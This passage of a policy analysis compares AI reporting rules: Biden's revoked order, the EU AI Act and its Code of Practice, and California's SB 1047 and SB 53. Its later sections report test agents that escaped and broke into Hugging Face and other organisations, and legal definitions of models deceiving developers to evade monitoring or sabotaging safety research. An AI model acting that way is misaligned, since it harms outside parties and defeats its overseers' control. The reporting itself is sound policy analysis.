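A better reason to doubt the order's legality was that the reporting duty had no end date. The Institute for Law & AI thought the main public arguments against the order were legally dubious, but pointed out that earlier surveys had covered an industry's condition at a single time, while section 4.2 required information "on an ongoing basis". When Congress renewed the Defense Production Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush had objected even to peacetime surveys of industry as an intrusion. The January survey was therefore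 on firmer legal ground than the quarterly reports would have been, though no court ruled on either.

Opponents also worried about the precedent. Chilson told the hearing that the order's reasoning had no limiting principle, so a later president could use the Defense Production Act to demand other firms' secrets. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its models on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that Hegseth was probably relying on Title I, a far more coercive power than the one Biden had used. But Biden's order had made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all.

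### Would reporting have helped China?

Mace told the hearing that the greatest security risk in AI was losing America's lead to China, and that compulsory reporting might scare off new developers or drive them abroad. Mehra compared the requirements to tying one's shoelaces together at the start of an arms race, and warned that compliance could delay products. Chinese developers did not have to report to the Commerce Department, so any burden would fall only on American firms.

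Supporters of reporting can reply that filing a report delays nothing. Neither section 4.2 nor the proposed rule gave Commerce any power to stop a training run or hold back a release, and a company could keep training and releasing models while it answered the bureau's questions. On red teaming, section 4.2 required only test results, although Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, told the hearing that developers would have to submit to government-run red teaming.

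The estimated burden also supports the reply. BIS estimated 5,000 hours for the whole industry, which is the work of two or three full-time employees. Even at $500 an hour, that would cost $2.5 million, while Heim and Koessler estimate that a single training run of 10^26 operations costs $70 million. BIS wanted the rule, and nobody had the chance to measure the real burden. But if its estimate was ten times too low, the work would still have occupied only about 25 people at some of the richest companies in the world. The rule also covered foreign branches, so an American company could not have escaped the duty by moving a laboratory overseas.

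The order provides little evidence about whether reporting slows developers, because the quarterly reports never began. When the order was repealed on 20 January 2025, the same day DeepSeek released R1, American developers had answered only one survey, which is unlikely to have slowed them much.

The reports would also have created a risk of theft, which an estimate of working hours leaves out. Mace cited a warning by John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution that the reports would give a foreign adversary a target list. The Commerce Department would have held the locations of the country's largest AI clusters and descriptions of how each company guarded its weights. Hackers had broken into the Commerce Secretary's email account in 2023. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing it, yet it proposed that companies send their first notices by email.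 The Act restricts officials from publishing what they receive, but it does not protect the reports from spies. China would have gained far more from obtaining the reports than from the time American firms spent writing them.

The way officials used the reports could also have delayed releases. Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies "need to meet that bar". The order set no such requirement, but a company that believed him might still have postponed a release until Commerce seemed satisfied. No estimate of paperwork would have included that delay.

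### Revocation

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. He did so in Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Trump's order cancelled dozens of Biden's measures. It criticized unpopular, inflationary, illegal and radical practices in general terms, but gave no reason specific to AI. Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which described the revoked AI policies as barriers to American innovation and called for AI systems free of ideological bias. A White House fact sheet called the old requirements unnecessarily burdensome but did not state how large the burden was.

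Neither of Trump's orders discussed the reporting duty separately. The duty took up a few paragraphs of the 2023 order, which ran to more than 100 pages and in which Chilson counted 136 reports, guidance documents and other tasks for federal agencies. Much of the Republican opposition concerned other parts of the order, such as those on discrimination and disinformation. The duty ended with the rest of the order, and the government never published a finding on whether the survey had produced useful information.

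At the hearing in 2024, Mace complained that the order's new powers had no logical end date, and Huddleston warned that agencies rarely give power back. The reporting duty instead lasted less than fifteen months. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order with a signature, but repealing a statute takes a vote of both houses of Congress. Biden's defenders knew that an order was a poor substitute for a law. Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that the president had to act because Congress would not. Congress had passed 31 laws since the start of 2023, about half of them to name post offices. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution said at the hearing that Congress could end the dispute over the Defense Production Act by legislating, but it had passed no reporting law by the time Trump took office.

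## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union had already passed a statute, the AI Act, when Trump revoked Biden's order. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Changing these duties requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

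Most of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. Articles 51 to 55 cover general-purpose models and impose the heaviest duties on those with "systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the law, defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, could spread widely, and could significantly affect the EU's market, public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives examples, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. Unlike California's definition of catastrophic risk, the EU's sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage.

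### From the first notice to release

Suppose an American company plans a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the European threshold, and intends to sell the model in Europe. The Act applies even though the company is based abroad, and the company must appoint a representative in the EU. *Article 52* of the Act gives the company two weeks to notify the European Commission once it knows the run will cross the threshold. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, the notice must include the estimated compute and how it was calculated. If the company does not send a notice but the Commission learns of the model, the Commission can still designate the model as a systemic-risk model.

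The company may attach evidence that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the European Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when the company hears of the decision. If the Commission rejects it, it treats the duties as having applied since the model crossed the threshold.

During development the company must also keep technical documentation on the model's design, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption. It sends this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, only when the office asks. It gives businesses that build products on the model a second set of documents explaining what the model can and cannot do. It must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements unless their models carry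 systemic risk.

Article 55 adds four duties for developers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find flaws; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents "without undue delay"; and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. The American order of 2023 did not require developers to test their models.

Once the company has met these duties, it can release the model without the Commission's approval.

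### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or how many days "undue delay" means. The Commission asked independent experts to fill in such details, and in July 2025 it published the resulting *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and companies choose whether to sign it. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that a company following the Code is complying with the Act, so the company does not have to prove compliance some other way.

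If the company in the example signs the safety and security chapter, it must set out in advance, in a safety framework, how much risk it will accept. It may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Before release, it sends the AI Office a Model Report, which describes the model, the risks the company identified, its precautions and any outside evaluations. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the security rules, which cover theft of unreleased weights, including by the company's own staff.

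The Model Report also has to cover some internal use. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal analysis from the AI-testing organisation Apollo Research, points to a requirement that a company describe how it uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The company must also outline the techniques it expects to use to improve the model over the next six months. Officials would find this valuable because they would learn something about the next model as well as the current one. But the report is due when a model goes on the market, so a company that uses its best model only internally may never have to file one for it.

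Most of this information stays confidential. The Code requires companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only when publication would help assess or reduce systemic risks.

For serious incidents, the Code replaces "undue delay" with deadlines. The period runs from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
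| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company must report an incident even if it only reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Companies have longer to report a death than a data breach, perhaps because they can usually recognise a breach sooner than they can establish that a chatbot contributed to someone's death. When the Code appeared, the law firm Latham & Watkins complained that it left open the criteria for what to report. If companies disagree about which breaches are serious, the five-day deadline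 for reporting them is of limited use.

More than two dozen companies had signed the Code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code could slow Europe's development and use of AI and expose trade secrets. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said other parts of the rules were harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions were an overreach. Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign.

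Kaplan's second complaint has some basis. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes requirements on companies' internal responsibilities, "risk culture" and whistleblower protections, none of which Article 55 mentions. The experts could answer that a company cannot reliably assess risks if nobody is responsible for doing so and staff are afraid to speak. Meta is still bound by the Act and has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. It also gave up a year of leniency, because the AI Office promised that until August 2026 it would treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith.

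### The AI Office's powers and their first use

Before August 2026, the AI Office depended on companies' cooperation. It can now demand information and documents, and it can fine a company that does not respond or that gives incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, or if the Commission's scientific advisers issue a formal alert, the office can evaluate the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the office can appoint independent experts for this and demand access to the model, including its source code.

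Depending on what it finds, the Commission can order the company to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU, or have the model withdrawn or recalled. A company that expects a recall may prefer to resolve the problem with officials before release.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The 3% limit therefore applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, and a start-up with no sales up to €15 million. Procedural rules in force since 10 August 2026 let a company see the Commission's file and answer its preliminary findings (reproduced in Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

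Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the Commission had made its first regulatory move under the new powers by requesting information from more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The requests followed several hacking incidents that involved models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, later said that the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

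The Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations led to closer scrutiny. OpenAI and Anthropic had both voluntarily given documents to the AI Office, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests in October. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

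Stanciuc wrote on 6 December that, according to Bloomberg, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Neither company has been formally accused of breaking the law.

The episode is a fair test of whether mandatory powers add anything to voluntary disclosure. The companies disclosed the breaches themselves, but they chose which documents to provide. The new powers let the AI Office specify what was missing and penalise a misleading answer. The replies are confidential, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether they contained anything important missing from the first documents.

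The AI Office has few people for this work. Agence Europe, a news service that covers the EU's institutions, reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Next Web counted 36 in the unit that would use the new powers. By either count, there is roughly one official for each company that received a request in August, and those officials also have to read Model Reports, handle incidents and prepare evaluations. The European Commission can also call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents. Most of the experts hold academic posts, so they are better suited to advising on difficult questions than to working through a company's files.

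The public does not know how many models developers have notified the Commission about. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Outsiders could compare a full list with independent estimates, such as Epoch AI's, and ask about any models missing from it.

### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic were testing the models involved in the summer's breaches and had not yet put them on the European market. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model is "placed on the market or put into service". The exclusion is meant to avoid undermining research and development, according to *Recital 25* of the Act's preamble, as published by the Future of Life Institute.

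Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He believes its drafters never envisaged agents that escape during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an account of the Euronews report, also gives the view of an unnamed Commission official. The official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but argued that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The breach affected some of Hugging Face's EU customers. The Commission compares the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

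The comparison explains why the Commission wants to act, but it does not fit the Act's wording well. As Pistillo notes, putting a system into service means supplying it for first use, or for the company's own use in the Union, "for its intended purpose". OpenAI did not supply its agent to Hugging Face, and breaking into the platform was not the agent's intended purpose. Article 2(8)'s exception for testing in real-world conditions hardly fits an accidental escape either, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory.

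The duties themselves give the Commission a better argument. Article 55 requires a company to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale or use (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*). The duty to notify can also arise before a model exists. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with its main pre-training run, and the law firm Freshfields explains that the duties on risk and security apply throughout that lifecycle. If the exemption covered everything before release, those parts of the law would have almost no effect.

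One way to reconcile the provisions is to hold developers responsible for how they develop any model they put on the European market. A careless test would then count against a company only if it later sold the model in Europe. Bloomberg's sources suggested a related theory, that the breaches could amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission would then have to show that the company had neglected a risk it was already obliged to assess, rather than that an escaped agent had been "put into service".

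The Act may not cover every model that a company uses only internally. Pistillo concludes that internal use probably brings an AI system under the Act, unless the company developed and uses it solely for scientific research. The case for coverage is weaker for a general-purpose model on its own, because the Act refers to placing such models on the market and does not mention putting them into service. The Commission's guidance narrows this gap by treating a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The Act could therefore cover a model that runs part of a public service, but might not cover one that only helps a laboratory in California with its research.

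Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle these questions. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that Virkkunen considers the existing rules perfectly adequate for rogue agents. Whether they are adequate depends partly on where an agent ends up. According to the official, the Commission could act after an escape that harmed a company in Paris, but it could not act on the same failure if the only victim were a hospital in Ohio.

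### Cost, delay and the simplification package

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. They said unclear and overlapping rules threatened Europe's ability to compete. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models began on schedule a few weeks later. Mistral signed the Code of Practice that summer.

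The best-known official cost estimate covers high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment software. In 2021 the Commission put the cost of compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. It did not estimate costs for general-purpose models because its original proposal had no rules for them, and measured figures for those costs are still lacking.

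If a developer employed 50 specialists on its European duties at €200,000 each, it would spend roughly €10 million a year. That is a few per cent of the hundreds of millions that a leading AI system costs to develop, and the companies that build such systems already do much of the testing for their own reasons. But Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a training run at the European threshold would require only about $7 million in rented computing. A small laboratory that needed the same team could spend more on compliance than on the run. The cost objection is therefore weak for OpenAI or Google and much stronger for the smaller European developers that the EU hopes to encourage.

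Critics also blame European regulation for late or missing products, though the prominent cases mostly involve laws other than the AI Act. Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026) describes a dispute over Apple's decision not to launch its Siri AI in the EU. The dispute concerned the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Virkkunen replied that nothing in that law blocked the product and that Apple had made its own choice. Meta's AI assistant reached Europe in 2025, well over a year after its American launch, following objections from privacy regulators. A Model Report could also delay a release, although the Code lets a company acting in good faith file an interim version and complete it up to 15 business days later.

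The complaint about legal uncertainty is better founded. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, the Code leaves room for argument about which incidents are serious, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers testing. The Commission answers that its guidelines and the Code show companies clearly how to comply. Virkkunen also says that the Act already covers AI agents because its rules do not depend on a particular technology. A law written that broadly can cover new products without an amendment, but companies may not know how it applies to them until the Commission brings a case.

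The European Commission conceded part of the critics' case in November 2025, when it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. It said consultations had revealed difficulties in putting the Act into practice. The package's main relief was a delay to the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. The amended text of July 2026 left the notification procedure for systemic-risk models unchanged.

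The package also reopened the question of how freely the AI Office may choose its cases. According to Agence Europe, an early compromise among the member states would have required the office to open proceedings over certain AI systems whenever it had a reasonable suspicion of a breach. A second compromise allowed but did not require it to do so. That discretion would help a small office concentrate on the most serious cases but make it harder for companies to predict which suspected breaches it would investigate.

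## California: a vetoed bill and the law that replaced it

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, which the Legislature passed in August 2024. The Assembly voted 48–16 for it and the Senate 30–9, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later, he signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, which requires much less of companies.

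### What SB 1047 would have required

The first bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a developer would have reached the cost threshold at about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become responsible for the new version.

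Under the vetoed bill, a developer had to protect the model against sophisticated hackers, write a safety protocol and build the capability for a "full shutdown" before training began. Before using the model for anything except training or evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not use or release the model.

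The vetoed bill would have required each developer, from 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the audit. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general, even if nobody had been hurt. Safety incidents would have included the theft of a model's weights, or a model acting without a user's request, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

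The bill would have let the attorney general sue for damages or ask a court for an injunction, but it would not have required officials to approve models in advance, as licensing would. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

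### Start-ups, open models and Congress

Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups, organised a letter against the bill in which founders argued that responsibility for misuse belongs to the people who misuse a model, and that a developer cannot foresee everything its customers will do. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill's thresholds were arbitrary and could shift, so the bill would end up burdening start-ups.

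The bill's text partly addresses the second complaint. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but the bill fixed the cost threshold at $100 million, adjusted only for inflation. Few start-ups spend that much training one model. But many build on models that larger companies give away, and they had reason to worry that the bill might reduce that supply.

Opponents feared that the bill would require developers of open models to be able to shut down copies that strangers had downloaded, which is impossible. Meta was the obvious example because it released the leading American open models. Wiener's side could respond that the bill's definition of a full shutdown covered only the copies a developer controls.

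The rules on modification were a more serious problem for open models. A developer's safety protocol had to describe how its tests dealt with later changes to the model, including the removal of safeguards. Anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model at little cost. If a court decided that the modified version posed an unreasonable risk, the developer could not lawfully have published the original. Clearer drafting would not have settled the disagreement over this restriction. Supporters of the bill thought it was right, since nobody can recall a model from the internet after learning that it helps people make weapons. Opponents thought it would end open release of the best models because of dangers nobody had yet demonstrated.

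Eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives, led by Zoe Lofgren, urged Newsom to veto the bill. They argued that it focused on extreme scenarios and neglected existing harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, that it relied on testing standards nobody had yet developed, and that it might drive companies out of the state. Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".

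Wiener replied that the bill covered any developer doing business in California, so a company could not avoid it by moving its headquarters. The bill required developers to "consider" federal guidance and industry practice and otherwise to take reasonable care. A court would have compared a company's precautions with those of developers of similar models. That gave companies some basis for choosing precautions, but the members of Congress were right about the state of the science, as Anthropic's August 2026 risk report later confirmed.

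Supporters, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thought waiting for mature tests was the greater risk. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, opened with a statement by current and former employees of frontier AI companies who believed in the technology's benefits but warned of dangers as severe as human extinction.

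### The veto and the second bill

Newsom said he objected to the bill's choice of targets. In his veto message, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to even the most basic tasks if a large model performed them, and that it didn't consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He still believed there was a problem to solve, and thought a California-only law might be justified if it was based on evidence.

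SB 53 doesn't meet Newsom's objection to SB 1047. It kept the 10^26 threshold and also ignores where a model is used, but it demands less of developers. *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, a summary by Kumayama, Levi and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, says Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because he found it overly burdensome. That explanation fits his decision to sign SB 53 better than his veto message does.

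After the veto, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts to lead a working group on frontier models. One was Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed SB 1047. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. It compared AI developers' private knowledge with what tobacco companies had known and concealed about smoking and cancer.

Wiener based SB 53 on the report, and legislators then narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the Office of Governor Newsom promised that the law would build public trust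 while continuing to spur innovation.

### SB 53, duty by duty

The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It places some duties on all frontier developers and others only on those with revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI policy, contains the full text.

| Duty | Every frontier developer | Only above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
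| Safety framework | – | Publish it, follow it and review it yearly |
| Transparency report at release | Basic facts about the model | Also summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | – |
| Risks from internal use | – | Send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months |
| False statements | None about catastrophic risk | None about following the framework |
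| Whistleblowers | No retaliation or gagging | Also an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty | – | Up to $1 million per violation |

A large developer's framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the precautions that follow, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

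The basic transparency report mostly describes the product. It gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on those uses and a way to contact the company. Only large developers must add information about risks, including how far they involved outside evaluators, and a developer that involved none can comply by saying so.

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require harm: theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth requires no harm and occurs when a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would have covered far more near misses, and SB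 53's narrower definition left out the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.

The 15-day period starts when the developer discovers the incident, and the report goes to the Office of Emergency Services. The 24-hour report goes to whichever police or public safety agency is best placed to act. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, complained that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days. That is true, but the first report needs only a date, a short description, why the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and the company can amend it later.

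Only large developers face the civil penalty. A company with $400 million in revenue that concealed a fatal incident would break the law but would not face that penalty. The trade groups argued that the law's coverage should depend on the risk of the model rather than the size of the firm. The working group had also cautioned against customary company-level thresholds, arguing that small firms such as DeepSeek can build influential and risky models.

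The maximum penalty of $1 million is small for a large developer. It equals 0.2% of $500 million in revenue and 0.005% of $20 billion, while the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of turnover. The trade groups still called $1 million excessive for a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, so a late form could bring a fine far below the maximum. Kumayama and colleagues note that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI, although a false framework might violate older advertising laws.

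### Trust, verification and low promises

Large developers choose their own safeguards but can be penalised for failing to follow them or for misstating them. Singer and colleagues trace the name for this approach, "trust but verify", to the working group's report. The approach suits a field in which good practice may change within months, because a list of tests written into law in 2025 might already be obsolete.

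Anthropic, which supported the bill, added that without a legal duty, competition might tempt companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes as models become more powerful.

But the law also gives companies a reason to make weak or vague commitments. Suppose one developer commits to outside testing before every release, while a second says only that it will consider outside testing where appropriate. If both skip the testing, the first has violated its framework and may owe $1 million, while the second has not violated its own.

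A company can also weaken its commitments after publishing them. It must justify the change but has 30 days to do so, so a model could be on sale before the public reads the explanation. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan for federal legislation from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), makes this its central criticism of the state laws, which do not guarantee that a framework is adequate. ARI would have a federal regulator set minimum standards for every framework and never lower them, and would have government examiners check that companies comply.

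SB 53's defenders can answer that the public can at least compare frameworks. Journalists, customers and rival firms can see when one company promises less than another and ask why. This pressure works best on companies that care about their reputation for safety, and those are probably not the companies that most need it.

### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The law's first public test came within six weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking that framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

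The framework called for special safeguards to keep models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing the model. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model.

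The company also had to show that the model lacked such autonomy. It relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement, and acknowledged having no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, did not find the framework ambiguous.

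OpenAI's good faith might protect it against the charge of making a false statement, because the law excuses false statements that a company made in good faith and with reasonable grounds. The law has no such exception for failing to follow a framework, so a court would have to decide what the framework, which OpenAI wrote, required. If a later clarification can settle what an unclear promise meant, a company can use vague drafting as a defence.

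Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that a violation would be especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it has announced no finding on the complaint. Because OpenAI had published its framework and safety report, outsiders could make a specific accusation, and the company had to answer it in public. Both would have been unlikely if OpenAI had filed the documents confidentially.

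### Who may blow the whistle

Because the bill no longer requires audits, the state depends heavily on employees to tell it about false reports. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

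The protection is strong for those who qualify. In court, an employee need only show that the disclosure probably contributed to the dismissal or other retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way anyway. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and the company may have to pay the employee's legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share disclosures with directors each quarter.

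The whistleblower chapter also covers more models than the reporting duties do. It applies to any foundation model a frontier developer makes, including a small distilled model that falls below 10^26 operations. An employee could warn the attorney general about such a model even though the company had no duty to report on it.

Many people who might notice a problem do not qualify for protection, however. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility. One removed contractors, so an outside specialist hired to test a model by attacking it has no protection under the new chapter. SB 1047 would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers. An engineer with no responsibility for safety must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but may not help if the conduct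 is dangerous but lawful. The new chapter does not name journalists or independent testing organisations as recipients of reports.

The trade groups, by contrast, objected that existing law was sufficient and that researchers could reasonably disagree about what counts as a "specific and substantial danger". The phrase is vague, but its vagueness also discourages employees from reporting, since they risk their jobs if a court later disagrees with them.

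### What the state has received

The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs a secure portal through its cybersecurity centre. Developers and members of the public can use it to submit reports confidentially, according to the office's page for the portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office must review incident reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public.

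The office has not published how many reports it has received. Its first annual summary of critical safety incidents, anonymised and aggregated, is due from 1 January 2027. The attorney general must also begin publishing a similar summary of whistleblower reports. A summary that lists no incidents would be hard to interpret, and anonymity may be hard to preserve because so few companies qualify as frontier developers.

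The law does not require such a summary of the assessments of internal use. It lets the office pass incident and employee reports to the Legislature, the governor or the federal government, but that provision does not mention those assessments. Singer and colleagues think California will need stronger arrangements for evaluating models and more information about serious incidents. One of their co-authors, Michael Chen, has since joined the office.

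### Reporting how AI builds AI

SB 1047 would have treated internal use much like release. It would have required developers to test a model before using it for anything except training or evaluating that model. A company would therefore have had to assess the danger of a new system before using it to work on its successor's code.

SB 53 relies mainly on the quarterly confidential summaries to cover models that stay inside the company. According to the committee's analysis of the bill, the most serious risks may emerge well before a model reaches the public. An earlier version would have made companies publish their internal assessments. The trade groups called even the confidential summaries unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain them.

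The duty has two weaknesses. First, a company must summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so it has little to send if it assesses little. The company also writes the framework that describes how it approaches such risks, and it may propose a different reasonable schedule for the summaries. Second, the summaries concern catastrophic risk, so they need not include how much of the company's research AI now performs.

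That last question has become urgent for people who expect AI to speed up its own development. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, told a Senate subcommittee that AI already writes almost all the code at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and that both plan to automate the rest of the research process. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now runs the AI Futures Project, put the chance of this by the end of 2028 at about 50%. People at the companies would then depend on AI-written explanations to understand what their own laboratories were doing.

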